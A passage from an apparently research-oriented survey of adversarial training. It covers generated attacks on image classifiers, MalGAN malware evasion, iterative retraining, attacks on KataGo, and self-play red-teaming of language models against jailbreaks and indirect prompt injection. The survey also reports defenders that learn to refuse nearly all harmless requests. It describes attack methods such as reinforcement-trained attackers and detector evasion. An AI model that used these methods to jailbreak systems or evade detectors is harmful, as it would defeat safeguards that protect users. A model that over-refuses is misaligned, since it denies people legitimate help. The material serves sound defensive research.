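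It is also unclear why the pairs helped, since they contributed only about ten small gradient steps. Jalal and colleagues suggest that these steps moved the network away from one solution and let PGD training reach a better one. A random change to the weights might do the same, so the content of the images may matter less than the result suggests.

If Jalal and colleagues used too many generated pairs, the classifier could overfit to the generator's artefacts and end up guessing at random, even on real images. This shows that poor generated data can ruin retraining, though it doesn't test the effect of wrong labels, because the pairs have no labels.

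The pairs also rely on the assumption that two similar images belong to the same class. On CelebA, where the classifier had to tell men from women, the search often found faces with features of both, and the two images could differ in small but meaningful ways, such as facial hair. Before retraining, the classifier gave different answers for 57% of the pairs that met the distance limit. In a new search after retraining, it did so for 22%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed at 97%, but the classifier became less confident about borderline faces. Lower confidence seems reasonable for a face that people would also find ambiguous, but it would be a mistake if the small difference changed the class.

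Defense-GAN cleans each image before classifying it, by replacing it with the closest one a GAN's generator can make. An attack by Jalal and colleagues reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST to 3%. GanDef regularises a classifier's features by training the classifier so that a discriminator cannot tell from its outputs whether an image was attacked.

### Changing only the style

A developer can also keep the label by changing only features that should not affect it. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, did this with StyleGAN, an image generator whose latent code has separate parts for coarse features, such as pose, and fine ones, mainly colour. Their method, AdvMix, first finds a code that reproduces a training image. It then keeps the coarse part, $z_\parallel$, and searches for the fine part, $z_\perp$,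 that the classifier handles worst:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{z_\perp} L\big(\theta,\, G(z_\parallel, z_\perp),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The training objective is the usual min-max, with a change of style instead of a pixel perturbation. The search starts from several random styles and follows the gradient from each, staying close to the starting style so that the image remains realistic.

Gowal and colleagues compared AdvMix with random style changes to test whether the search was worthwhile. In one experiment, they used a linear classifier to recognise red, green and blue digits and varied how often each colour appeared in the StyleGAN model's training data.

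| Share of red digits in StyleGAN's training | Random styles | AdvMix |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced colours | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| 99% red | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| 99.9% red | 53.6% | 85.0% |

Random changes worked slightly better than the search when all the colours were common. When nearly everything was red, random sampling rarely produced a green or blue digit, while the search kept finding them because the classifier got them wrong. Searching is therefore most useful when the generator can make the difficult cases but rarely makes them by chance.

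On CelebA, AdvMix raised the accuracy of a smile detector from 90.2% to 92.3%, while random style changes raised it to 90.4%. AdvMix also improved accuracy on three other attributes by 1.1 to 2.1 points. PGD training with a budget of 8/255 lowered accuracy on all four attributes. The tests used ordinary photographs, so AdvMix's gains show better generalisation, not resistance to an attacker who searches for new styles.

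AdvMix assumes that fine style never changes the label, and Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that it is often hard to know whether this is true. Changing the colours of a face probably does not affect whether it is smiling, but it can add make-up, so a classifier that detects make-up would train on wrong labels.

### Rendering road scenes

With a conventional graphics program, the developer can know the label exactly. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, wrote a renderer with 35 backgrounds and 36 car models that places one to three cars on a road and adjusts properties such as brightness and contrast. Because the program sets each car's position, it can also output the correct box around the car.

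They trained a car detector on 1,500 of these images and measured its precision (the share of predicted boxes that contain a car) and recall (the share of cars it finds). Both were about 98% on ordinary rendered images. They then searched for images on which either figure fell below 75%, added 750 of them to the training data and retrained. The next table gives results on a separate set of counter-examples from all the search methods.

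| Added to the training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| Counter-examples from random search | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| Counter-examples from evenly spread search | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| 250 counter-examples similar to earlier failures | 76.6% | 88.1% |

The evenly spread search did best, probably because its images were more varied. However, it took 92 seconds to find each counter-example, compared with 30 for random search. For the last row, Dreossi and colleagues recorded the conditions of each failure in a table and looked for patterns. One set of failures often involved white cars driving away on forest roads. Focusing on such conditions produced 329 counter-examples in 10,000 tries, compared with 103 for random search, and gave similar accuracy with a third of the added images.

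The comparison with cropped and blurred copies is somewhat unfair. Those copies contain no new scenes, so some of the gain may come from having more scenes to learn from. A better test would add 750 new rendered images without checking whether the detector got them wrong.

Dreossi and colleagues also repeated the process. The first search took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50. Precision on ordinary rendered images rose from 98.5% to 99.7% in the best model of the third round. The growing search time suggests that mistakes were becoming rarer, but only among scenes this renderer could make. Training and testing both used rendered images, so the experiment does not show whether the detector would improve on real roads. *VERIFAI* (2019) later made the method available in a toolkit for testing AI systems.

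### Malware that must still run

Malware raises a different validity problem, because a modified program is useless to the attacker if it no longer works. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) represents each program as a list of ones and zeros that record which of 160 system functions it calls. The generator, MalGAN, can only add calls, since removing one, such as a call that writes files, could break the program. If the original list is (1, 0, 1, 0) and the generator proposes (0, 1, 1, 0), the result is (1, 1, 1, 0).

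The attacker does not know the detector's parameters but can submit programs and see its verdicts. Training repeats three steps:

1. Generate altered malware and submit it to the detector with some harmless programs.
2. Train a substitute network to reproduce the detector's verdicts.
3. Use the substitute's gradient to make the generator's malware look more harmless.

A random forest detector, which takes a vote among many decision trees, caught 95.4% of the original malware in the test set but only 0.2% of the altered versions. When MalGAN and the detector were trained on different programs, the detector still caught only 0.8% of the altered versions. By contrast, a random forest caught 91.0% of malware altered by an earlier gradient-based attack that had been adapted to this kind of detector.

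Hu and Tan then added MalGAN's output to the detector's training data. The retrained detector caught 100% of those examples. When they retrained the generator against the new detector, detection fell to 0% within one epoch. They repeated this cycle ten times, with the same result each time. The detector had learned to recognise the current generator's output, but not altered malware in general. Wang and Yu's image classifier had a milder form of this problem.

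The experiment favours the attacker in some ways, because MalGAN can add any number of calls and the detector treats some calls as evidence that a program is harmless. A detector whose malware score could never fall when a program gained calls would be immune to this attack, though it might be less accurate on ordinary programs. Hu and Tan report only how much malware the detectors caught, so the retrained detectors may also have raised more false alarms.

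They also changed only the lists of calls and did not build or run the altered programs. Adding an unused call should be harmless, but a real test would have to confirm that the malware still does what its author wants. Later generators work closer to the actual file. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) describes one, GAPGAN, which attacks detectors that read a program's raw bytes. Generated network traffic must also be usable in a real attack. If a generator changes a connection's total size without changing its packets to match, no attacker could send the result, and training on it may teach the detector only to spot the mismatch.

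## Retraining in rounds on newly generated attacks

Hu and Tan retrained their malware detector ten times, and each time a newly trained generator evaded it. Their experiment followed a general procedure in which a developer alternates between attacking a model and retraining it on the attacks that worked. Retraining usually fixes the failures the developer has found, but it may do little against new attacks.

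### The retraining loop

Each round has four steps:

1. Attack the current model.
2. Label the inputs it gets wrong and store them.
3. Retrain the model on a mix of ordinary data, the new attacks and some older ones.
4. Attack the retrained model, which starts the next round.

Developers can give the attacks they generate the original input's label, but attacks that turn up in use are harder to label. Thakur, Ding and Li (2020), in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, gave each attacked image the label of the most similar clean image, which was correct about 98% of the time for one attack. Pixel similarity is usually a poor guide to what a photograph shows, so the clean images probably included each attacked image's original, which a defender may not have.

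If $S_j$ is the set of attacks made on the model of round $j$, then round $k$ looks for

$$\theta_{k+1} \approx \arg\min_{\theta}\Big[\sum_{(x,y)\in\text{clean}} L(\theta,x,y) \;+\; \sum_{j\le k}\;\sum_{(x,y)\in S_j} L(\theta,x,y)\Big].$$

The stored attacks stay the same as $\theta$ changes, so training cannot lower the loss by weakening them, as it can in one-step training. But the sum contains no attacks generated against the new model, so the developer learns how well the model resists them only in the next round.

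Generating attacks more often keeps them better matched to the network's current weights but takes more computation. Suppose a developer trains for 100 epochs of 500 updates each, using a 10-step attack. The table shows the number of passes through the network for each training image.

| Attacks renewed | Passes for attacks | Passes in total | Age of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every batch | 1,000 | 1,100 | 0 updates |
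| Every round of 20 epochs | 50 | 150 | Up to 10,000 updates |
| Once per deployed version | 10 | 110 | Up to 50,000 updates |

PGD training generates new attacks for every batch. That is impractical when an attack is slow to make, needs a person to check its label, or comes from outside attackers. Some of the Go-playing attackers described below, for example, took over a thousand GPU-days to train.

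### One round of retraining

Thakur and colleagues ran the loop once. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network that had 92.4% accuracy on clean images, added up to 50,000 attacked images to its 50,000 training images, retrained it and attacked it again. Two of their attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, search for a very small change that produces a wrong label. Another, GAP, uses a generator to make one fixed pattern that the attacker adds to every image. The table gives the results with 50,000 attacked images.

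| Attack | Success rate before retraining | Accuracy on old attacks after retraining | Success rate of a new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 82% | 91.1% | 13% |
| FGSM | 92.8% | 90.2% | 44.7% |
| DeepFool | 99% | 90.1% | 99% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 90.8% | 99% |

The retrained network classified the old attack images almost as well as clean ones. But when Thakur and colleagues ran Carlini–Wagner again with the retrained network's gradients, it succeeded 99% of the time. For FGSM, using 9,000 stored attack images instead of 50,000 raised the new attack's success rate by only three points, to 47.8%. Generating attacks on the retrained network is therefore more useful than storing more attacks on the old one.

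The 99% figures may somewhat understate how well retraining worked. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner had no fixed limit on the size of the change here, so they could enlarge it until the label flipped, and they would probably have succeeded against a PGD-trained network too. A fairer test would compare the size of the changes before and after retraining, which Thakur and colleagues do not report.

They concluded that retraining is an effective defence because few real attackers have continuous access to a network's gradients. Their only evidence about attackers without that access comes from GAP, which uses a single fixed pattern that a network can easily learn to ignore. Hu and Tan's attacker, however, succeeded using only the detector's classifications.

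### Feeding detected attacks back into a spam filter

An operator can also collect attacks from the inputs that a deployed model receives. *Introducing Adaptive Continuous Adversarial Training (ACAT) to Enhance ML Robustness* (elShehaby, Kotha and Matrawy, 2024) develops this idea for a spam filter that classified 98.1% of ordinary emails correctly. The attack it uses, TextFooler, queries the filter and replaces words with near-synonyms until the classification changes.

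A second network, the detector, reads the filter's internal activations just before the final output, where a small change in wording can have a larger effect. It flags emails that someone seems to have altered, and the operator adds them to the next retraining session. Because the detector runs offline, it does not delay the filter. Classifying 10,000 emails took 12.6 seconds, compared with 41.7 seconds when the detector checked each email first.

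On a test set that mixed altered and unaltered emails, the filter's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 86.7% after one retraining session and 88.0% after three. However, elShehaby and colleagues made 505 altered emails by attacking the original filter, and describe no new attack on the retrained ones. The 88.0%, like the 90.8% that Thakur and colleagues measured on old attack images, is therefore little evidence of accuracy against a new attack. TextFooler needs only the filter's outputs, so a spammer could run it again after every update.

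The detector might also work less well on real email than in the test, where it caught every altered email but flagged 7% of the normal ones. If one email in a hundred were altered, it would flag about 100 altered emails and 690 normal ones in every 10,000. elShehaby and colleagues also duplicated some emails to balance the data before splitting it, so copies of training emails may have ended up in the test set and raised the detector's score.

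The retraining data also needs labels, and the detector does not determine whether a flagged email is spam. Reversing the filter's label on every flagged email, on the assumption that the filter was wrong, would mislabel most of the normal emails that were flagged.

### Forgetting earlier attacks

Retraining on new attacks can make a model vulnerable to old ones again, a case of catastrophic forgetting. An attacker could then return to an earlier method. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, measured this on CIFAR-10. They trained a network on ℓ2 attacks, then fine-tuned it for ten epochs each on StAdv (which moves pixels slightly), ℓ∞ attacks and ReColor (which changes the colours), in that order. The table shows accuracy when each update used only the newest attack. The last column counts images that the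 network classified correctly under all four attacks.

| Latest training attack | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| StAdv | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 5.9% |
| ℓ∞ | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 7.7% |
| ReColor | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |

Accuracy under StAdv rose to 54.5% and then fell to 3.9% after two more updates. Accuracy under ℓ2 attacks dropped during the StAdv update but recovered during the ℓ∞ update, presumably because defending against either of these two kinds of small change helps against the other. A model therefore seems to forget less when the new attack has more in common with the old ones.

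One remedy is to limit changes to the parameters that mattered most before. elShehaby and colleagues used elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which in its usual form minimises

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\big(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}}\big)^2,$$

where $F_i$ estimates how strongly the model's earlier predictions depend on parameter $i$. With EWC, the spam filter's accuracy on its original training emails stayed at about 99.6%. Plain fine-tuning let it fall as low as 97.8%, but led to much higher accuracy on the test set with altered emails, at 96.4% compared with 88.0% for EWC. elShehaby and colleagues call this difference insignificant because the confidence intervals mostly overlap. But their standard deviations over five runs give 95% intervals of about 95–98% and 87–89%, which are well apart. EWC thus gave up about eight points on the attacked test set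 to save less than two on ordinary email.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training* (SSEAT), combined two other remedies. One is replay, which keeps some old examples for later training. To choose them, SSEAT makes several altered copies of each image, for example by changing the colours or cutting out a patch, and counts how many copies get the same label. If eight out of ten agree, the image's uncertainty is 0.2. SSEAT then sorts the images by uncertainty and picks them at regular intervals, so the stored set of 1,000 contains both easy and borderline cases.

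The other remedy is distillation, which trains the current model to give outputs similar to the previous model's. SSEAT applies it to the replayed images, giving each model a different altered copy. The table shows the network's CIFAR-10 accuracy after training on a series of attacks.

| Training | FGSM | PGD | DIM | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attack at a time, no remedy | 68.2% | 72.5% | 71.2% | 60.5% |
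| SSEAT | 74.9% | 78.4% | 74.1% | 81.9% |
| Ordinary PGD training | 71.6% | 78.0% | 70.4% | 83.0% |

Clean accuracy rose by 21 points, while accuracy under the attacks rose by 3 to 7. Without a remedy, the network had evidently lost more accuracy on clean images than on earlier attacks. In a separate test, replay alone accounted for most of the recovery, with 82.0% clean accuracy compared with 82.9% for replay and distillation together.

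These results are weak evidence of security. All the tests were black-box, and the attacks came from a fixed list of published algorithms. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 32/255 lowered SSEAT's accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 78.4% to 76.7%, which suggests the attacks were not very strong. When Wang and colleagues trained on 1,000 images per stage, the network classified about 92% of attacked images correctly but only 78.8% of clean ones. The network may have learned to recognise traces of these attacks, as in label leaking.

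### Limiting how far an attack moves the output

Dai and colleagues tried to reduce forgetting by making the network's outputs less sensitive to attacks in general. They start from a bound on the difference between a network's average losses under two attacks, $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$, where $\mathcal{L}_1$ is the larger. With probability at least $1-\rho$,

$$\mathcal{L}_1 - \mathcal{L}_2 \;\le\; \frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(d_1(x_i)+d_2(x_i)\big) + M_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\rho)}{2n}}.$$

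Here $d_1(x_i)$ and $d_2(x_i)$ are the largest ℓ2 distances by which the two attacks can move the network's logits (raw class scores) on image $x_i$. The sum runs over $n$ sampled images. $M_1$ limits how fast the loss can change with the logits, and $M_2$ is the largest possible loss. If one attack moves the logits by 0.8 on average and the other by 0.5, and $M_1 = M_2 = 1$, the difference in loss is at most 1.3 plus a sampling error. With 10,000 images and $\rho$ = 0.05, that error is about 0.014.

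The bound compares two attacks on the same network, so it limits forgetting only indirectly. If the updated network has a low loss under the new attack, and neither attack moves its scores much, its loss under the old attack must also be fairly low. Dai and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d(x_i).$$

Here $d(x_i)$ is the same kind of distance for the attack used in training, $m$ is the number of training images, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Dai and colleagues approximate the distance with a single attack step to save time, so the training does not fully control the quantity in the bound.

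They also compared ways of choosing attacks during each update. The developer can use only the newest attack, use the most damaging known attack for each image, or draw one attack per batch with a probability proportional to its recent loss. For example, two attacks with losses of 0.3 and 0.5 would get probabilities of 37.5% and 62.5%. The next table gives results after all four attacks and compares them with those of networks trained from scratch on all four at once.

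| Training | Accuracy under all four | Last update | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 2.5% | 3.1 h | 16.1 h |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 19.2% | 4.2 h | 27.9 h |
| Drawn by loss | 29.4% | 2.3 h | 15.7 h |
| Drawn by loss, with penalty | 34.9% | 3.4 h | 26.9 h |
| Most damaging attack | 36.0% | 8.5 h | 26.8 h |
| From scratch, random attack | 30.8% | 13.2 h | 13.2 h |
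| From scratch, most damaging attack | 37.4% | 61.1 h | 61.1 h |

Continuing to train on old attacks did more to prevent forgetting than the penalty. Drawing from all known attacks gave 29.4% accuracy without the penalty, whereas using only the newest gave 19.2% even with it. Adding the penalty when drawing from all known attacks raised accuracy by 5.5 points. Training on the most damaging attack took almost the same total time and did slightly better without a penalty, but its last update took two and a half times as long. The penalty is therefore most useful to a developer who has to respond to new attacks quickly.

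The penalty also helped before the new attacks were introduced. After training on ℓ2 attacks alone, the network had 48.2% accuracy under StAdv with the penalty and 2.1% without it. With the penalty, accuracy under all four attacks together was 31.3%. The three later updates raised this by less than four points, so most of the final robustness came from the initial training. On CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch did better than repeated fine-tuning.

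### KataGo's updates

Dai and colleagues chose their attack types in advance, so no attacker looked for a new kind of weakness after each update. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied adaptive attackers in the board game Go, where players take turns placing stones and can capture a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, plays far better than any human, but some of the same researchers had earlier found a strategy that beat it in 97% of games.

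This cyclic attack gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then captures the whole ring. An amateur could avoid the loss by capturing the small group first, but KataGo evaluates the danger incorrectly. The attacker is a small network trained against a fixed copy of KataGo. It can query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but has no access to the parameters. It otherwise plays so weakly that amateurs can beat it.

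Since December 2022, KataGo's developer has included the attack in training by starting some of the games that KataGo plays against itself from cyclic positions. The share of these games was 0.08% at first and later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker then stopped working, but each later version the researchers tested lost to newly trained attackers. The table gives win rates when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move (64 are enough for superhuman play). The last column compares the computation used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, with that used to train KataGo.

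| KataGo version | Training against cyclic attacks | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 9% |

The attackers' win rates since May 2023 show that a year of updates had not removed KataGo's weakness. The rise in those rates does not show that KataGo became weaker, because the attackers had different amounts and kinds of training.

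Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on the December 2023 version that did not use a ring. It led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules then stopped it from recapturing, and it won 91% of games at 512 positions per move. In February 2024, the developer added positions from this attack and the latest cyclic one to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 version, this attack's win rate fell from 91% to 0%, and the cyclic attack's fell from 65% to 3%. A new cyclic attacker then reached the 75% win rate shown in the table after 293 GPU-days of further training.

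### Nine rounds against KataGo

KataGo's developer used few attack positions and updated them rarely, so Tseng and colleagues ran a more intensive loop. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until its win rate stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. KataGo played the attacker in 18% of its training games. In the rest, it played itself to preserve its general strength. The researchers also kept all the games from earlier rounds in the training data, which worked as a form of replay.

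When KataGo searched 256 positions per move, it quickly learned to win over 95% of games against the attacker it was training against. It also kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds, so forgetting was not the main problem. But the ninth attacker beat the final KataGo in 59% of games at 4,096 positions per move and 42% at 65,536.

All nine attackers used rings, but varied the ring's size and location, the surrounding stones and the shape of the small group inside. People find these versions about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's defence against one did not carry over reliably to the next. Progress was slow because each round mostly fixed one version of the weakness.

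Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers outside the loop. One started from an early attacker that had not yet learned to use rings, and it never played the intermediate versions of KataGo. With 5% of the computation that had gone into KataGo, it still discovered a cyclic attack and won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. But it won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096, and the other attacker also failed when KataGo searched more. The nine rounds had therefore made KataGo harder to beat, at least for attackers with limited training.

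The rounds also reduced KataGo's ordinary playing strength. The original network won 66% of games against the final one when both searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng and colleagues report that the attacks in the loop took 18 times as much computation as the defences. Nine rounds of attack took about 5,100 GPU-days, which implies fewer than 300 for the nine rounds of defence. The ninth attacker's total computation was 26% of KataGo's, but most of KataGo's came from its original training, before the loop began.

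A developer could easily stop retraining too early if new attackers do poorly and the defence seems finished. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did relatively poorly, but the ninth attacker, which trained for longer, also beat the versions of KataGo from those rounds. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training and that KataGo had not been more robust in those rounds.

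To test whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead. A cyclic attacker fine-tuned against this program won 78% of games, even when the program searched 65,536 positions per move. They suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, because a program that always faces an opponent with the same blind spots is unlikely to discover them.

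*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes defending against any fixed attack as "quick and easy". Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, but that developers would first need much more efficient ways to find varied attacks. They also suggest updating the program while an attacker is still learning to exploit it, so the attacker has no fixed target.

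## Language models trained against attacker models

Several groups now train a language model, the defender, against an attacker that is still learning, much as Tseng and colleagues suggested for Go. The attacker is also a language model. It writes text meant to make the defender fail, and both learn from the outcome. This is self-play even when the attacker and defender are separate models.

Most of this work deals with jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives help it should refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, the attacker gets the model to follow instructions it should ignore. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides these instructions in something the model reads while it works, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Researchers restrict where the attacker may write, for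 example to the body of one email, instead of setting a perturbation budget.

### Why the attacker learns by reinforcement

Image generators learn from a gradient passed back through the pixels, which works because a pixel can change by a tiny amount. Words are discrete, so text cannot change this way. The attacker chooses each word by sampling, and an ordinary gradient cannot pass through that choice. The outcome of an attack may also come much later. For example, whether an agent emails a password to a stranger can depend on dozens of steps, some in outside software.

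Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each finished attack. If $\pi_\phi(a)$ is the probability that an attacker with parameters $\phi$ writes the text $a$, and $R(a)$ is its reward, then

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(a)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(a)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a)\big].$$

The right side contains the gradient of the attacker's probabilities but no gradient of the defender. In practice, the attacker generates several attacks, and training makes those that score above average more likely. Suppose the attacker writes four emails, and one succeeds and earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.25, so the successful email gets a weight of +0.75 in the update and each of the others gets −0.25. If all four fail, every weight is zero and the attacker learns nothing from them, so it is hard to train an attacker against a very robust defender.

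Gradients can still guide a search over text. GCG, a well-known jailbreak method, uses them to find a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply. But the search requires access to the model's parameters and has to start again for each attack. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier attempts to train on such searches sometimes took hours per attack.

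### The defender's second reward

A defender rewarded only for avoiding harm could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Liu and colleagues saw something close to this when they tested LLM-LAT, an existing defence, on a Llama model. The defence removed nearly all harmful answers, but the model went from answering 92.4% of harmless test requests to answering 0.4%.

Their own method, Self-RedTeam, therefore gives the defender two rewards, one for harmless replies and one for refusing the right requests. If each is worth 1 point, the totals are as follows.

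| Request | Defender's reply | Harm reward | Refusal reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Replies safely without refusing | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Gives harmful help | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Helps | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Half of the starting requests are harmless. A defender that refuses everything averages 1 point, while one that always judges correctly averages 2. Without the refusal reward, both would average 1. The attacker's game rewards are the reverse of the defender's, so it also gains when it gets the defender to refuse a harmless request. It receives a further reward for rewriting requests without changing whether they are harmful. Without this reward, it could change the mix of harmful and harmless requests that makes refusing everything score worse than judging correctly.

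An agent trained against an attacker is also rewarded for finishing the user's task. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the defender should ignore the injected instructions and still do the job, while the attacker is rewarded if its attack is valid and achieves its goal. The two sides' rewards are not exact opposites, because an agent that stops work at the first suspicious sentence denies the attacker a reward without earning the one for finishing the task.

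### From a fixed target to repeated rounds

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write questions meant to make a chatbot reply offensively. Before any training for this task, the attacker wrote half a million questions, 3.7% of which succeeded. After reinforcement learning with only a light penalty for departing from the original model's way of writing, over 40% succeeded. The chatbot stayed fixed throughout these experiments.

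In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) retrained an attacker model and a target model in rounds. They started both from the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model and wrote about 2,400 hostile prompts by hand, 1,700 of them for training. In each round, the attacker wrote variations on prompts that had worked before, and the target answered them. Separate reward models then scored each answer for safety and helpfulness. The attacker trained on the new prompts that drew unsafe answers, and the target on its own best answers.

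An answer has to pass both the safety and helpfulness thresholds to enter the target model's training data. In one example from MART, a refusal scored 0.91 for safety but 0.27 for helpfulness, so it failed. A reply that explained that tax evasion is illegal and suggested lawful ways to save scored 0.91 and 0.85, so it passed. This filter serves the same purpose as a second reward, although MART uses supervised training instead of reinforcement learning.

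After four rounds, the target broke the safety rules up to 84.7% less often on hostile prompts, and its helpfulness on ordinary prompts stayed stable. The starting model had little safety training, so it had a lot of room to improve. By the last round, the target's behavior on the attacker's prompts had largely stopped changing, and Ge and colleagues had to sample several answers per prompt to collect enough training data.

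Even with four rounds, the target trains on old attacks for long stretches. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that keeps renewing a pool of attacks during training. The method is called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, or R2D2 (*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, 2026). Mazeika and colleagues report that R2D2 resisted GCG better than any earlier defence.

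HarmBench is a set of 510 harmful behaviours for comparing attacks and defences. Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. They found that no attack or defence worked well in every case, and that larger models were not more robust. The length of the replies could also change a measured success rate by up to 30%, so attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare.

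*SEAS* (Self-Evolving Adversarial Safety, 2024) is another method that improves the model with new adversarial data in each round. On the paper's own tests, after three automatic rounds, its model was about as safe as GPT-4 and slightly less safe than Llama3-8B-Instruct, which experts had red-teamed extensively.

### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

Self-RedTeam updates the attacker and the defender continuously instead of in rounds. A single model plays both roles. As the attacker, it receives one of 26,000 plain requests and rewrites it, making a harmful request look innocent or a harmless one look suspicious. As the defender, it answers the rewritten request. In each role, it first writes reasoning that the other role never sees. A separate model, WildGuard, classifies whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal.

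Liu and colleagues compare each reward only with the average for the same role, because the two roles have opposed rewards. They found this critical for training one model in both roles.

They also give a theoretical reason to train the two roles together. Suppose the judge scores every reply between −1 and 1, and a plain refusal scores 0. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The defender could always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium is at least 0. If some prompt led to a score below 0, the attacker could do better by always using that prompt, which contradicts the equilibrium. The reply to every prompt must therefore score at least 0, which is the theorem's definition of a safe reply.

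This result is limited because "safe" only means rated safe by the judge, and training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The training also uses rewards other than the theorem's simple score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach and use the theorem mainly as motivation.

The next table shows their results for Qwen2.5-14B, an openly available model that had already been through safety training. The first two columns give the share of disguised harmful requests that drew harmful replies on two benchmarks. The third gives the share of harmless requests that the model answered, and the last gives its win rate against GPT-4o in a test of general helpfulness. "Chat examples" are ordinary conversations mixed into the training.

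| Further training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 74.2% | 95.6% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 9.4% | 51.4% | 96.8% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 5.4% | 27.2% | 97.1% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks and chat examples | 12.2% | 50.5% | 96.9% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and chat examples | 8.0% | 37.2% | 96.3% | 38.1% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 4.7% | 30.8% | 94.7% | 37.7% |

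Self-play worked better than training on fixed attacks, both with and without the chat examples. The defender trained on fixed attacks soon became almost perfect against them, but it did worse than the self-play defender on other benchmarks. Similarly, Thakur and colleagues' retrained network resisted old attacks but not new ones. Attackers trained against a fixed defender tended to repeat one tactic.

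Self-play with only the two rewards kept the model willing to answer harmless requests, but its win rate fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding chat examples restored the win rate but lost part of the safety gain.

On Qwen, the version without private reasoning gave fewer harmful replies than the recommended version and had almost the same win rate. On a Llama model, however, it answered only 52.8% of the harmless requests made to look harmful, compared with 93.6% for the recommended version. The refusal reward evidently discourages blanket refusal but doesn't always prevent it.

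Liu and colleagues report improvements of up to 95%. For the Llama model, this was a fall in harmful replies to plainly worded requests from an already low 6.3% to 0.3%. Attacks that adapt to the model were harder to stop. X-Teaming, in which one model plans an attack over several conversation turns, succeeded 76% to 88% of the time against three Qwen models before training and 62% to 80% afterwards. The success rate of PAIR, which refines a single prompt, fell from 21.8% to 10.8% on the 14-billion-parameter model.

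A model trained with one judge might learn to exploit that judge's errors. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained a model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and still found large improvements when WildGuard scored it. Other judges scored the results on X-Teaming and PAIR. The gains are therefore unlikely to come only from exploiting WildGuard's errors. Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks, mostly because it also trains on the attacker's turns.

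### Gemini and instructions hidden in email

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5. The company generated attacks in advance with automated searches, then fine-tuned the model on them, rather than using self-play.

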